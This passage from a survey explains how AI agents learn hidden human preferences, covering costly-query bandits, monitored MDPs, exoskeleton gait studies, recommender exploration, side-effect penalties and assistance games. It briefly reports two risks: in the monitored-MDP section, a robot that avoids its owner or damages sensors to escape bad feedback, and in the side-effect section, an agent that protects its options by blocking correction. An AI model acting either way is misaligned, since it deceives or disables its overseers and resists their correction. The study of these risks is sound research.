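By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret of a turn equals √(Γ × information). Jeon and Van Roy prove that the agent can gather at most K ln(4T) of information in T turns, which grows very slowly. An agent that keeps its information ratio under control can therefore lose only so much before it runs out of things to learn. For information-directed sampling they obtain

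regret ≤ √(33 ln(4T)) × K^(3/4) × T^(3/4)

Leaving aside the logarithm, the average loss per turn shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4).

The proof compares information-directed sampling with a modified Thompson sampler, which chooses an arm in the usual way, then asks about it with probability √(K/T) and otherwise pulls it. Information-directed sampling minimises the information ratio, so its ratio can't be larger than the modified sampler's. But the same steps give the modified sampler the same guarantee, so the theorem shows that a few well-spaced questions are enough to avoid linear regret, not that information-directed sampling spaces them better.

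The bound is also very loose. An agent can lose at most 2 per turn, but with 16 arms the bound exceeds 2T until T reaches about a billion. The inequality behind the bound holds for any asking probability, and setting that probability to (K/T)^(1/3) gives a bound of order K^(5/6) T^(2/3), up to logarithms, which is tighter whenever T is larger than K.

Jeon and Van Roy compared information-directed sampling with explore-then-exploit agents in simulations with 16 arms, averaging over 10 randomly drawn problems. The explore-then-exploit agents explored for 3,200 or 16,000 turns, enough to try each of the 32 actions 100 or 500 times. They still sometimes missed the best arm, and their regret kept growing in proportion to time. The regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly as the square root of time. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that its true rate is √(KT), as in ordinary bandits.

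A rough calculation gives the square root. Once the agent has m answers about each arm and has pulled each at least m times, it mistakes another arm for the best only if their values differ by less than about 1/√m. Under a uniform prior, the probability of a gap that small is also proportional to 1/√m. Multiplying the gap by its probability gives an expected loss per turn of about 1/m. Since the agent asks at a rate proportional to its expected loss, m grows like √T, and so does total regret.

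The same calculation weakens the case against exploring first. An agent that knew T could explore for a number of turns proportional to √T. It would lose an amount of order √T while exploring and about 1/√T a turn afterwards, which over T turns also adds up to order √T. The simulated agents explored for much longer than that unless T was very large. Trying all 32 actions evenly loses about 1.05 a turn, so they had lost roughly 3,400 and 17,000 before they began to exploit. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a badly chosen exploration phase but weaker evidence against exploration phases in general.

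### How the price and the prior change the result

Jeon and Van Roy keep the query fee and the prior fixed. In Krueger and colleagues' model, the agent pulls an arm on every turn and can see the reward from that pull for a fee, c. This is an ordinary bandit when c is zero, but if c is high enough, the agent should never query and should always take the arm its prior favours.

Between these extremes, the hard cases are arms that are close in value. If two arms differ by g, the agent needs about 1/g² observations to tell them apart and loses c/g² by making them. Committing to the wrong arm loses gT. The two losses are equal when g = (c/T)^(1/3), and each is then c^(1/3) T^(2/3). With c = 1 and T = 1,000, the hardest gap is 0.1, and the agent loses about 100 whether it investigates or guesses wrong. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proves that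 no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Multiplying c by eight doubles the bound.

In an ordinary bandit, worst-case regret grows only as √T, because testing two nearly equal arms loses little reward. *The Cost of Information* reports that even a small penalty for each observation makes regret grow faster in bandits where the situation changes from turn to turn. Allowing some observations without a penalty lowers total regret, but it slows its growth only if their number exceeds a threshold.

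These worst-case results are consistent with the square-root growth in the simulation, because a worst-case analysis can choose the hardest gap for each T, while a uniform prior rarely produces it. If most people's favourite options are nearly tied, an agent tested only on uniform priors may do worse than its simulations suggest. Exact ties can also cause trouble. An ordinary bandit agent loses nothing by switching between two equally good arms, but an agent that is penalised for each observation may keep looking for a difference that doesn't exist. Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021), in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that problems with one best arm differ fundamentally from problems with several when the agent has to request its rewards.

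The prior also treats each arm's preference as independent, so an answer about one arm gives no information about the others. People's preferences for different options are usually related. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) let similar options have similar rewards and gave each option its own observation fee. One of their algorithms learned about an option with a high fee by paying to observe similar options with lower fees. In their simulations, that algorithm's regret hardly changed as the highest fee rose, while the other methods' regret increased.

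Schur and colleagues also proved a result that qualifies the case against exploring first. When the agent knows T, any policy in the pay-to-see model can be replaced, with no more expected regret, by one that makes all its paid observations at the start and then commits to a single arm. The agent learns nothing on unpaid turns, so moving them to the end loses no information. The length of the observation phase depends on what the agent sees, so the agent can stop early when the best arm is clear.

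This theorem doesn't carry over directly to Jeon and Van Roy's problem, where pulling an arm is enough to reveal its outcome and the agent serves the person indefinitely. It also assumes that rewards never change, whereas an agent serving a person whose tastes drift would need to ask new questions later. But it does help locate the fault more precisely, because it shows that an agent can safely learn first and act later if it knows how long it will serve and can decide from the evidence when to stop learning.

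Tucker and colleagues built a stopping rule of this kind. Their agent stops paying when one arm is clearly better, or when the largest plausible difference between arms is too small to justify the fee. When T is unknown, the agent assumes a short horizon and doubles it each time it runs out, keeping its earlier data. In a test on records of which news articles Yahoo's readers clicked, this doubling did not hurt performance.

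Krueger and colleagues had used a different rule to avoid stopping too soon. Their agent estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change its estimate of the best arm. It observes again only if the total fee for those observations is below a set fraction of the expected regret from committing now. When Tucker and colleagues tested this rule against their own, it committed earlier and was much more likely to choose the wrong arm. Those mistakes did little harm when the arms were close in value or time was short, but more harm otherwise.

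When actions lead to new situations, an agent can also save money by working out which rewards could affect its plans and paying to see only those. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess. Every game passes through it, so the agent will collect its reward anyway and gains nothing by paying to see it.

### Choosing whom to ask

Jeon and Van Roy adapted their problem from the *hidden-utility bandit*, which Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues described in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023). Pulling an arm in this bandit produces an item, such as an apple or a banana, whose value the agent doesn't see. Instead of pulling an arm, the agent can ask one of several teachers to compare two items. The teachers have the same preferences but differ in price and reliability (β).

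In the paper's main example, an agent recommends conferences to a PhD student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The average paper is worth 6.6 at ICLR and 5.6 at ICML, so the agent should recommend ICLR. If application papers were worth only 6, ICML would be better, by 5.2 to 5.0. A professor who never makes mistakes would rank the three kinds of paper in the same order in both cases, so the agent couldn't learn which conference to recommend however many questions it asked. A less reliable professor could help, because the agent can infer how far apart two options are in value from how often a noisily rational person chooses the worse one.

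That advantage exists only when the noise is moderate. The noisy professor in the example has β = 0.01 and picks a paper worth 8 over one worth 1 only 52% of the time. Distinguishing a value of 8 from a value of 6 would take tens of thousands of such answers.

Freedman and colleagues treat the whole problem as a POMDP and choose each action by simulating possible futures. They ran 20 versions of the conference problem, 25 times each, for 1,000 steps. Their agent earned more than agents that explored for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps, and learned the student's preferences more accurately. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. But the fixed-schedule agents always asked the professor with β = 0.01, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well a fixed schedule would do with a reliable teacher.

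In the second experiment, the arms were COVID-19 vaccines and the "teachers" were diagnostic tests. An agent that gave out vaccines at random and never ran a test earned slightly more on average than one that chose which tests to run, probably because testing cost so much. But the random agent never found out which vaccine worked best, one of the trial's two aims.

The planner needs a small set of possible preferences so that the agent can update its belief exactly. Jeon and Van Roy prefer information-directed sampling partly because approximate versions can run with neural networks, where solving a POMDP is impractical. Their experiment, however, has only 16 independent arms.

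### Rewards that appear only under supervision

A household robot can't always get feedback by asking for it, because the owner may be out or a sensor may be broken. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this situation as two linked processes. The environment produces a reward after every action, and a *monitor* determines whether the agent sees it. The agent can influence the monitor, for example by moving to a room with a working sensor, but doing so may bring a negative reward from the monitor. The agent's goal is to maximise the total reward from both processes.

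If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no complaint, but the floor is still wet. Parisi and colleagues warn that the robot shouldn't conclude from the lack of feedback that all behaviour is equally good, and that it shouldn't avoid the owner or damage the sensors to escape bad feedback. Ideally, it would try uncertain actions while the owner is at home and then, when alone, use what it learned.

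Optimism fails here much as it does in the bandit. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect either a small coin or a large one, but it sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are as valuable as possible, so it collects the small one, which is closer. It doesn't observe the reward, so it gets no evidence against its assumption. Adding visible rewards elsewhere doesn't help, because the agent still has no reason to press the button.

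In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the agent learns how the monitor works and plans which rewards to observe. If some rewards can never be observed, no amount of exploration will identify the best behaviour. The paper therefore uses a minimax standard, under which the agent aims to do as well as it can assuming the hidden rewards are as bad as they could be. Mohammedalamen's *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* addresses the related danger that an agent will wrongly extend what it learned under supervision to situations where nobody can see the results. The proposed algorithm makes the agent act more cautiously in those situations.

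### Comparisons that are part of the service

In a *dueling bandit*, the agent offers two options on every turn and learns which one the person prefers. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the many versions of this problem. As in Jeon and Van Roy's bandit, the agent never sees a numerical reward. But the person receives the options being compared, so the agent doesn't have to give up a turn to ask.

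For the two meals, the agent could serve half a portion of each and see which the person prefers. If it believes with probability 0.7 that they want A, the mixed plate is worth 0.5 on average and a full plate of A is worth 0.7, so the comparison loses 0.2 of the value of a full plate of the preferred meal. Once the agent is confident that they want A, it can serve two half-portions of A, which avoids this loss but provides no new information.

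Thompson sampling becomes useful again under these conditions. The agent draws two guesses about the person from its belief and serves the best meal under each. Early on, the two meals often differ, so the person gets a mixed plate. As the agent learns, the meals match more often, and the comparisons gradually stop without a separate rule.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) applies the information ratio to feedback in which the person says only which of two sequences of behaviour is better. It cites earlier work showing that Thompson sampling also achieves sublinear regret, averaged over the prior, in this setting. So the failure Jeon and Van Roy found comes from combining hidden rewards with questions that are worth asking only for the information they provide.

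Many tasks don't allow such comparisons. An agent can serve two half-portions, but it can't book half of each of two flights. If it only describes the flights and asks which is better, the person again has to stop and answer.

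## What does exploration cost the people it is tried on?

Regret measures the total loss from exploration, but not how the person experiences that loss or whether they ever benefit from the exploration. One of the mildest losses is an unwanted message. In *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) imagined an operator in charge of several search-and-rescue robots at disaster sites who can't see what the robots see. The operator would want to hear about a trapped victim but probably not about every pile of rubble. Each robot has to learn which reports the operator cares about, partly by sending some that turn out to be unwanted.

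### What a report is worth

The robot tracks what the operator believes about the site and scores a report by how much it reduces the *weighted entropy* of that belief:

S = −Σ wᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

pᵢ is the probability the operator gives to possibility i, and wᵢ is how much they care about it. If every weight is 1, S is ordinary entropy. The operator's score is f(S before − S after), where f differs between operators. The weights and f make up θ.

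Suppose a location holds one of four objects, which the operator thinks are equally likely, and their weights are 10, 5, 1 and 1. The weighted entropy starts at 17 × 1/4 × ln 4, or about 5.9.

| Report | Weighted entropy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| "It isn't the first object" | 7 × 1/3 × ln 3 = 2.6 | 3.3 |
| "It isn't the third object" | 16 × 1/3 × ln 3 = 5.86 | 0.03 |
| "It's the second object" | 0 | 5.9 |

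The top two reports each rule out one possibility in four, so they would score equally under ordinary entropy. With these weights, ruling out the first object is worth about a hundred times as much as ruling out the third.

Under this measure, a true report can have a negative gain. If the operator gave the third object a weight of 0, ruling it out would have a gain of −0.3, because doing so makes the other objects more likely and increases the weighted uncertainty about them. Chitnis and colleagues acknowledge that weighted entropy no longer measures the expected amount of information.

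The function f determines whether the operator prefers several small reports or one large one. In the experiments, a report with a gain below 1 scored −10 and silence scored 0.001, so the robot would not report on the third object. Suppose it has ruled out the first object and is about to confirm the second. It can send two reports, with gains of 3.3 and 2.6, or wait and send one with a gain of 5.9. If f is the natural logarithm, the two reports score 1.20 + 0.94 = 2.14 and the single report scores 1.77, so the robot sends two. If f squares the gain, the two reports score about 18 and the single report about 35, so it waits and sends one. In a simulated search for one object on a 4-by-4 grid, the robot sent 0.39 reports per step with the logarithm and 0.25 with the square.

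### Learning what to report

The robot compares plans by their expected task reward and uses the operator's scores only to break ties, so it won't take even one extra step to produce a better report. Chitnis and colleagues proved that, with this ordering and an operator who can't affect the environment, the robot can plan its actions first and its reports second. The robot also explores only in its reports, so no victim has to wait while it learns the operator's tastes, unless useless messages distract the operator from something urgent.

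The robot starts with a guess at the weights and f. It then follows the ε-greedy rule, choosing a random report with probability ε. The operator returns a noisy score, and the robot trains a small neural network to predict these scores. Over the first 20 episodes, ε falls from 1 to about 0.01. If it falls by the same factor each episode, about a quarter of the robot's choices in those episodes are random.

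When the researchers changed the weights during training, the robot needed another period of exploration before it learned to give good reports again. Each change in the operator's tastes therefore exposes the operator to more unwanted messages. The method handles a change by raising ε again, so somebody has to notice the change first.

The operators were simulated, and they scored the robot at every step. Rating every message would be more work for a real operator than ignoring the useless ones. The scores also make learning much easier than when the reward is unobserved.

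### Trying gaits on volunteers

Atalante is a motorised exoskeleton that walks for people who can't move their legs. The reward is how comfortable a gait feels to the wearer, which isn't observed directly. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) recorded how much energy the wearers used, but they could learn nothing about the wearers' preferences from it because the machine did the work of walking.

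The researchers treated the problem as a dueling bandit and chose gaits by Thompson sampling. After each trial, the wearer compared the gait with the previous one and could suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials with different step lengths and decided when to end each trial. Afterwards, they tried the step lengths that the model rated best, average and worst, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the same order as the model.

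*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to six features of the gait, including step width and pelvis tilt. Six able-bodied volunteers, all new to exoskeletons, each spent about two hours, half of it on setup. After 30 trials, each volunteer compared the gait predicted to suit them best with four random ones. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it only once. In total, they preferred it in 20 of 24 comparisons, with 12 expected by chance. Four comparisons are too few to judge any one person's result, but the last volunteer may have spent an hour on trial gaits without getting anything useful from them.

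The algorithm increasingly chose gaits it expected the wearer to like, so the exploration should have become more pleasant as it went on. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, had a different aim. They wanted to map how much a person liked every kind of gait, which means trying mediocre ones when these are informative. To spare the wearer the worst of them, the researchers asked for one of four labels after each trial: very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant that the person felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. The algorithm considered a gait only if

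estimated value + λ × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad"

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an untried gait has an estimated value of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.4. With λ = 0.45, the estimate plus λ times the uncertainty is 0.78, so the gait stays on the list. With λ = −0.45, the sum is 0.42, so the algorithm avoids the gait. In simulations, lower values of λ led to fewer visits to the very bad region. With λ = −0.45, the algorithm predicted preferences outside that region about as well as it did with no restriction.

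With people, however, the researchers used λ = 0.45, which made the algorithm more likely to try unfamiliar gaits. They argued that an occasional bad gait was tolerable in this setting. Three able-bodied people each did 30 trials for learning and 10 for checking, with gaits drawn from 1,750 possibilities. In the checking trials, most of the predicted labels were within one category of the person's own. To protect the volunteers, the researchers left out gaits predicted to be very bad, so these trials couldn't show whether the algorithm was right to avoid them.

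All three studies used able-bodied people, although the device is for people with paralysis. The researchers expect the preferences of people with paraplegia to differ. The risks may differ too, because someone with little feeling in their legs may not notice that a gait is hurting them.

### What exploration does to recommendations

A recommender explores when it shows someone an item without knowing whether they will like it. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (2018), Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues measured how much exploration people tolerate. They asked more than 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. A panel showed five recommendations at a time, and the researchers filled between zero and five of the slots at random.

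Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* recommended films at random to find the worst harm exploration could do. With one or two random films, people reported no significant drop in how relevant, helpful or transparent the recommendations were. With more, their ratings fell significantly and they interacted with the recommendations much less. The drop in interaction limits what the system can learn, because people who ignore the recommendations provide little evidence about their tastes. A system that chose its experiments more carefully might be able to run more of them.

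The finding doesn't establish that one or two random films do no harm. If the researchers divided people evenly, each of the six conditions had only about a hundred people, so they could have missed a small effect. Each person also chose just one film, so the study can't show whether people would tire of random films after months of use.

Live services provide much larger samples. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) tested a system that took account of whether a user was likely to want something new or familiar. This raised a measure of overall enjoyment by 0.09% and the number of daily users by 0.05%, both statistically significant. The gains are small for any one person, though they matter to a large business. They can't be attributed to exploration alone, because the system also became better at recognising when people wanted the familiar.

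*The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a test that kept the recommendation algorithm the same but let some viewers see posts from fewer creators. The restriction applied to exploration content, meaning new or little-seen posts still collecting early reactions. These viewers opened such posts almost as often, but watched fewer of them for long:

| Engagement with exploration content | Change with fewer creators |
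|---|---|
| Views | −1.2% |
| Watched for 1 second | −4.9% |
| Watched for 3 seconds | −12.6% |
| Watched for 10 seconds | −16.7% |
| Watched to the end | −19.0% |

Meanwhile, people finished 0.5% more of the established posts. It seems that with fewer new posts to choose from, the system made worse matches and people went back to familiar content. If so, how much people lose from exploration depends partly on how good the untried options are. The test doesn't measure the full loss, since it didn't compare exploration with none. Watching a post to the end is also only indirect evidence that it did the viewer any good.

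Ordinary A/B tests, which give two groups different versions of a service, can also miss the benefit of exploration. If exploration in one group uncovers a good post, the system can recommend it to both groups. Only the first group bears the loss from exploring, but both groups improve, so the comparison shows no gain.

### Ways to limit the harm

The rescue robot explores only when little is at stake, and a recommender can do the same by reserving one slot in five for experiments. This works well when the stakes are obvious, but the agent judges them using the same incomplete knowledge of the person that led it to explore. A new snack is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an allergy the agent doesn't know about. The agent may also learn little about serious choices from low-stakes ones, since someone who enjoys surprising films may not want surprising medical advice.

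Some experiments can use simulated users instead of people. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built simulated users to test ways of asking people about their preferences. They report that the simulations reliably predicted how new algorithms performed on key measures when they went live. Simulation can therefore screen out bad ideas before real users encounter them, though it can't reveal a preference that the simulated users lack.

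Another approach is to stay near an option that the person already accepts. Stricter methods of *safe exploration* try an action only if even a pessimistic estimate of its value is acceptable, which corresponds to a negative λ in the exoskeleton rule. For example, a gait with the same estimated value of 0.6 might have an uncertainty of only 0.1 because it closely resembles one the wearer liked. With λ = −0.45, the left side of the rule is now 0.555, so the agent can try the gait. If the wearer is comfortable, the agent becomes more certain about similar gaits and can then try some that differ slightly more from the one the wearer liked.

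This depends on similar gaits feeling similar. If a slightly longer step suddenly pinches, the agent won't have predicted it. Caution can also keep the person from something much better. If the agent can reach an excellent gait only through gaits it can't yet predict to be comfortable, it will never try the excellent one. Li and colleagues made this kind of objection, calling such methods overly conservative for their purpose.

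An agent can also limit the total loss. Suppose a meal service knows that its usual dish is worth 0.7 to a customer, and promises to deliver at least 95% of that value over 100 evenings. The usual dish would be worth 70 in total, so the service can lose up to 3.5 on experiments. If untried dishes are worth 0.5 on average, each trial loses an average of 0.2 and the service can run 17. But the service never sees what a dish was worth to the customer, so it can't check that average. To be sure of keeping its promise, it has to assume that each new dish might be worth nothing. Each trial then counts as a loss of 0.7, so the service can run only five.

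### Keeping options open

Limits like these work best when the agent can stop and recover. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers gave it a faulty objective. The designers can correct the objective immediately, but that doesn't repair the equipment.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied what an agent should do before it can be sure what someone wants. In their *delayed-specification game*, the person reveals θ completely at some later time. Until then, the agent learns nothing about θ and can't make the person reveal it sooner. An empty restaurant is in this position when it prepares for a range of customers before anyone orders.

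The best plan maximises the sum of two quantities:

- the expected reward before the person reveals θ;
- the expected value of the best plan available from then on, averaged over the possible values of θ.

Suppose a robot is tidying a house for its owner, who is away, and finds a box of old letters on a shelf. There is a 90% chance that the owner doesn't care about the letters, in which case a clear shelf is worth 1 a day, and a 10% chance that the owner treasures them, in which case losing them is worth −5 a day. Leaving the box alone is worth 0. Throwing it out is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 a day on average, or 40 over 100 days.

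If the owner will answer after t days, the robot can wait and then clear the shelf only if they don't want the letters. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (100 − t), which is better than throwing the letters out now if the answer will come within 55 days. If the owner will never answer, the robot does better on average by throwing the letters out, even though this might be a terrible mistake.

The robot may also be able to clear the shelf and keep its options open by putting the box in the attic. Suppose this is worth −0.5 a day to an owner who treasures the letters, until the robot brings them back. Before the answer, the attic is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 a day. If the answer comes after ten days, the total is 8.5 + 81 = 89.5, compared with 81 for waiting and 40 for throwing the box out.

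This planning problem is easier than most that involve a hidden θ. If there is a fixed probability p that the person speaks at each step, the agent can solve an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

(1 − p) × average immediate reward + p × average value of the best future plan

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. A larger p puts more weight on keeping the future open.

Turner and colleagues used this idea to evaluate *attainable utility preservation*, an existing method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of random goals. In two small grid worlds, they compared a cautious agent that used this method with one that pursued only the written objective, and corrected both after ten steps. In the first world, where a careless agent would push a crate into a corner and leave it stuck there, the cautious agent scored higher on 780 of 1,000 random objectives.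 In the second, where a careless agent would bump into a pacing human, the cautious agent scored higher on only 493 of 1,000, and the researchers were unsure why the results differed. In both worlds, it did far better on the intended objective, which penalised the side effect, and only slightly worse on the exact opposite of that objective.

These results support keeping options open as a partial safeguard. An exoskeleton gait that hurts for a minute may leave every future choice intact, so a penalty for closing off options wouldn't count the pain. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent may protect its own options by preventing people from correcting it. The calculation also relies on the agent's probabilities for θ, which they acknowledge are hard to specify. For example, if the robot is certain that nobody treasures old letters, it has no reason to store them in the attic.

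### When one person's loss is another's gain

In the two-meal example, the person who puts up with the exploration also gets the better dinners afterwards. In a service with many users, one person can put up with the exploration while others benefit. Suppose a dependable film is worth 0.6 to everyone. A new film has a 30% chance of being worth 1 to everyone and is otherwise worth 0, and one viewing is enough to find out.

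The first viewer can expect 0.3 from the new film instead of 0.6 from the alternative, so they lose 0.3 on average by watching it. Each later viewer gains 0.12 on average, because 30% of the time they can watch something worth 1 instead of 0.6. With 100 viewers, the total gain is about 11.6, but the first viewer is still worse off. If the same person watches every time, they can expect to recover their loss by the third film after the experiment, while someone who leaves after the first film never recovers it.

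The burden is easier to defend if people take turns. With 100 viewers and 100 such films, each viewer could be the first to try one film, losing 0.3, and benefit from the other 99 experiments. Everyone would then gain about 11.6. But an agent that explores wherever it is most uncertain won't spread the burden evenly. It will tend to experiment on new users, because it knows least about them. People with unusual tastes may benefit less from experiments on others, because other people's tastes are a poor guide to their own.

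The same choice arises in exoskeleton research. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) contrasts methods that first collect preferences from many people with methods that learn only from the current wearer's trials. It takes the second approach, partly because collecting data in advance is expensive, so each wearer has to go through the exploration for their own gait. Pooling data would probably shorten later wearers' sessions, but earlier wearers would still have to go through the trials that produced the data.

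An assistant that picks a worse option for its user because what it learns will help other people is no longer acting only for that user. The total benefit may justify this, but the user can no longer rely on the assistant to choose what it thinks is best for them.

### What people have agreed to

The exoskeleton volunteers knew they were in an experiment, and the researchers worked under an institutional review board, a committee that oversees research on people. In the 2020 study, volunteers also controlled when each walk began and ended. The researchers didn't tell them when the checking phase started, because knowing might have changed their answers. This seems reasonable, since consent to exploration doesn't require a warning before every exploratory choice, and the volunteers had agreed to try a series of gaits and could still stop at any time.

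People who use a recommender are usually in a weaker position. They may have accepted general terms of service, but they can't normally tell which items are experiments, and they may be unable to turn the experiments off. They can scroll past a bad suggestion, but they never learn what the system would have shown them instead.

One defence of exploring without specific consent is that a service imposes untested choices on people even when it doesn't experiment. A service that shows everyone the same familiar films is still guessing, and it may never find out that it guessed badly. Asking permission for every odd recommendation would also take up more of people's attention than the recommendations do. This defence is fairly convincing when the loss is small and the same person is likely to benefit. It is much less convincing when the benefit goes to others, because the user had reason to expect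 the service's best guess. It fails when the harm could be lasting, since finding out about the mistake doesn't undo it.

A service could ask people once how much exploration they want and tell them whom it helps. That would respect their wishes and take little effort on their part, but it could bias what the system learns. If only adventurous viewers agree, their reactions will determine which new films everyone else sees. Those who decline would also share the benefits without bearing any of the losses.

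Some of the people affected by exploration have no way to consent to it. A car that tries a more aggressive driving style to learn what its passenger likes also exposes the driver in the next lane to that style. The passenger can't consent for that driver, so traffic law and safety standards have to set the limits on this kind of exploration, whatever the passenger prefers.

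## What changes when the person helps the agent learn?

In most of the examples so far, the person only reacts. They answer a question, rate a gait or send a meal back, and the agent works out what this reveals about θ. But a person who knows that an agent is watching can also choose an action to teach it something. For example, a cook might start with the ingredient that identifies the dish, even if it would normally go in last.

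In the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, the agent treats the person as part of the environment, so the model can't represent a person who acts to help the agent learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the person a second player, whose best action can depend on what the agent believes.

### Two players with one reward

An *assistance game*, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has these parts:

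- a set of states;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the agent;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible values of θ;
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a starting distribution over states and θ, which both players know, and a discount factor γ.

At the start, θ is drawn at random, and only the person sees it. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward. The person has a reason to teach and the agent has a reason to learn whenever doing so raises this shared reward, though the rules require neither. The hidden-goal model is the special case in which θ is a goal and the person follows a fixed strategy.

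Games where players share a reward but see different things are usually far harder to solve than a POMDP, because each player must track what the others have seen and believe. An assistance game is simpler because the person's only private information is θ.

The game becomes a POMDP if we imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the person a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The person applies the rule to their own θ, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ after seeing what they do. Each POMDP state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| states, where |S| is the number of world states and |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ. Solving the POMDP gives the best pair of strategies for the game.

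The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. If the person has four possible actions, there are 16 rules for two values of θ and 4,096 for six. The solution also assumes the players can agree on their strategies before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that designers can't program a person to follow such an agreement, though it might help train people to teach better.

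### Paperclips and staples

The action that brings the person the most immediate reward is not always the best signal of their preferences. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person and an agent make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The agent sees this choice, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

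Someone who thinks only about their own two items makes staples if θ is below 0.5 and paperclips if it is above. When the agent sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5, while 50 staples and 50 paperclips together are worth 50, so the agent makes 90 staples.

This is a poor result for a person with θ = 0.49, who likes the two items almost equally and would rather have 100 items than 90:

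| Person makes | Worth | Agent makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the agent's.

One of each is the person's best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Only 11% of people fall in this range, so teaching raises the average total by just 0.27, from 69 to about 69.3. Even an agent that knew θ exactly could raise it by only 0.28, so three possible signals provide nearly all the benefit of a perfect description of θ.

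Teaching works here even if the agent doesn't expect it. An agent that assumes the person is thinking only about their own two items infers from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5. This inference is slightly wrong but leads to the right action.

### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea with simulated people in a grid world. For the first half of the time, the simulated person steered a robot while the agent watched. The agent then started from a random square and collected reward on its own. The reward at each square depended on how close it was to 3 or 10 landmarks, and θ determined how much the person liked or disliked being near each one.

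An ordinary expert goes straight to the best square and stays there. The agent learns where that square is but little else, which is not much help if it later starts near a different good square. An instructive person instead chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward from the path. In the second, φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each landmark, and φ(θ) is the average the agent would expect from someone with preferences θ. The number η sets how much reward the person will give up to match that expectation. In one example, the instructive person visited both good areas instead of staying in the better one.

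Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that instructive demonstrations did better on every measure over 500 random values of θ. The agent's regret fell from 11.3 to 0.2 with three landmarks and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. With ten landmarks, the error in the agent's estimate of the reward fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The demonstrations seem to have taught the agent the parts of θ that affected its choices, but left much of the rest unknown.

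The simulated person knew how the agent learned and could calculate a good lesson for it, so the experiment measures how much an expert teacher could help. The results also depended on the agent's model of the person, and regret was lowest when the agent expected some errors. If the agent assumed that the person moved at random, it learned nothing from the path. If it assumed that the person was perfectly rational, many values of θ predicted the same path, so the person could not indicate the right one.

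### Solving the game faster

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through all the coordinator's rules. A standard planner works backwards from the end of the game. When it considers a plan for the agent, it already knows how the agent would respond to each thing the person might do. The person knows both θ and the state, so the planner can calculate their best action directly:

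V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max Σ T(s′ | s, aH, aR) V′(s′, θ)

V is the value of the agent's plan, and aR is the first action in it. The maximum is over the person's actions, aH, and the sum is over next states, s′, with T giving the probability of each. V′ is the value of the part of the plan that follows aH. This method finds the same optimal solution without having to consider every rule the coordinator could give. It can also handle noisily rational people, by averaging over their likely actions instead of taking the best one.

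Malik and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a person and an agent cook together and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients, the planning times were:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

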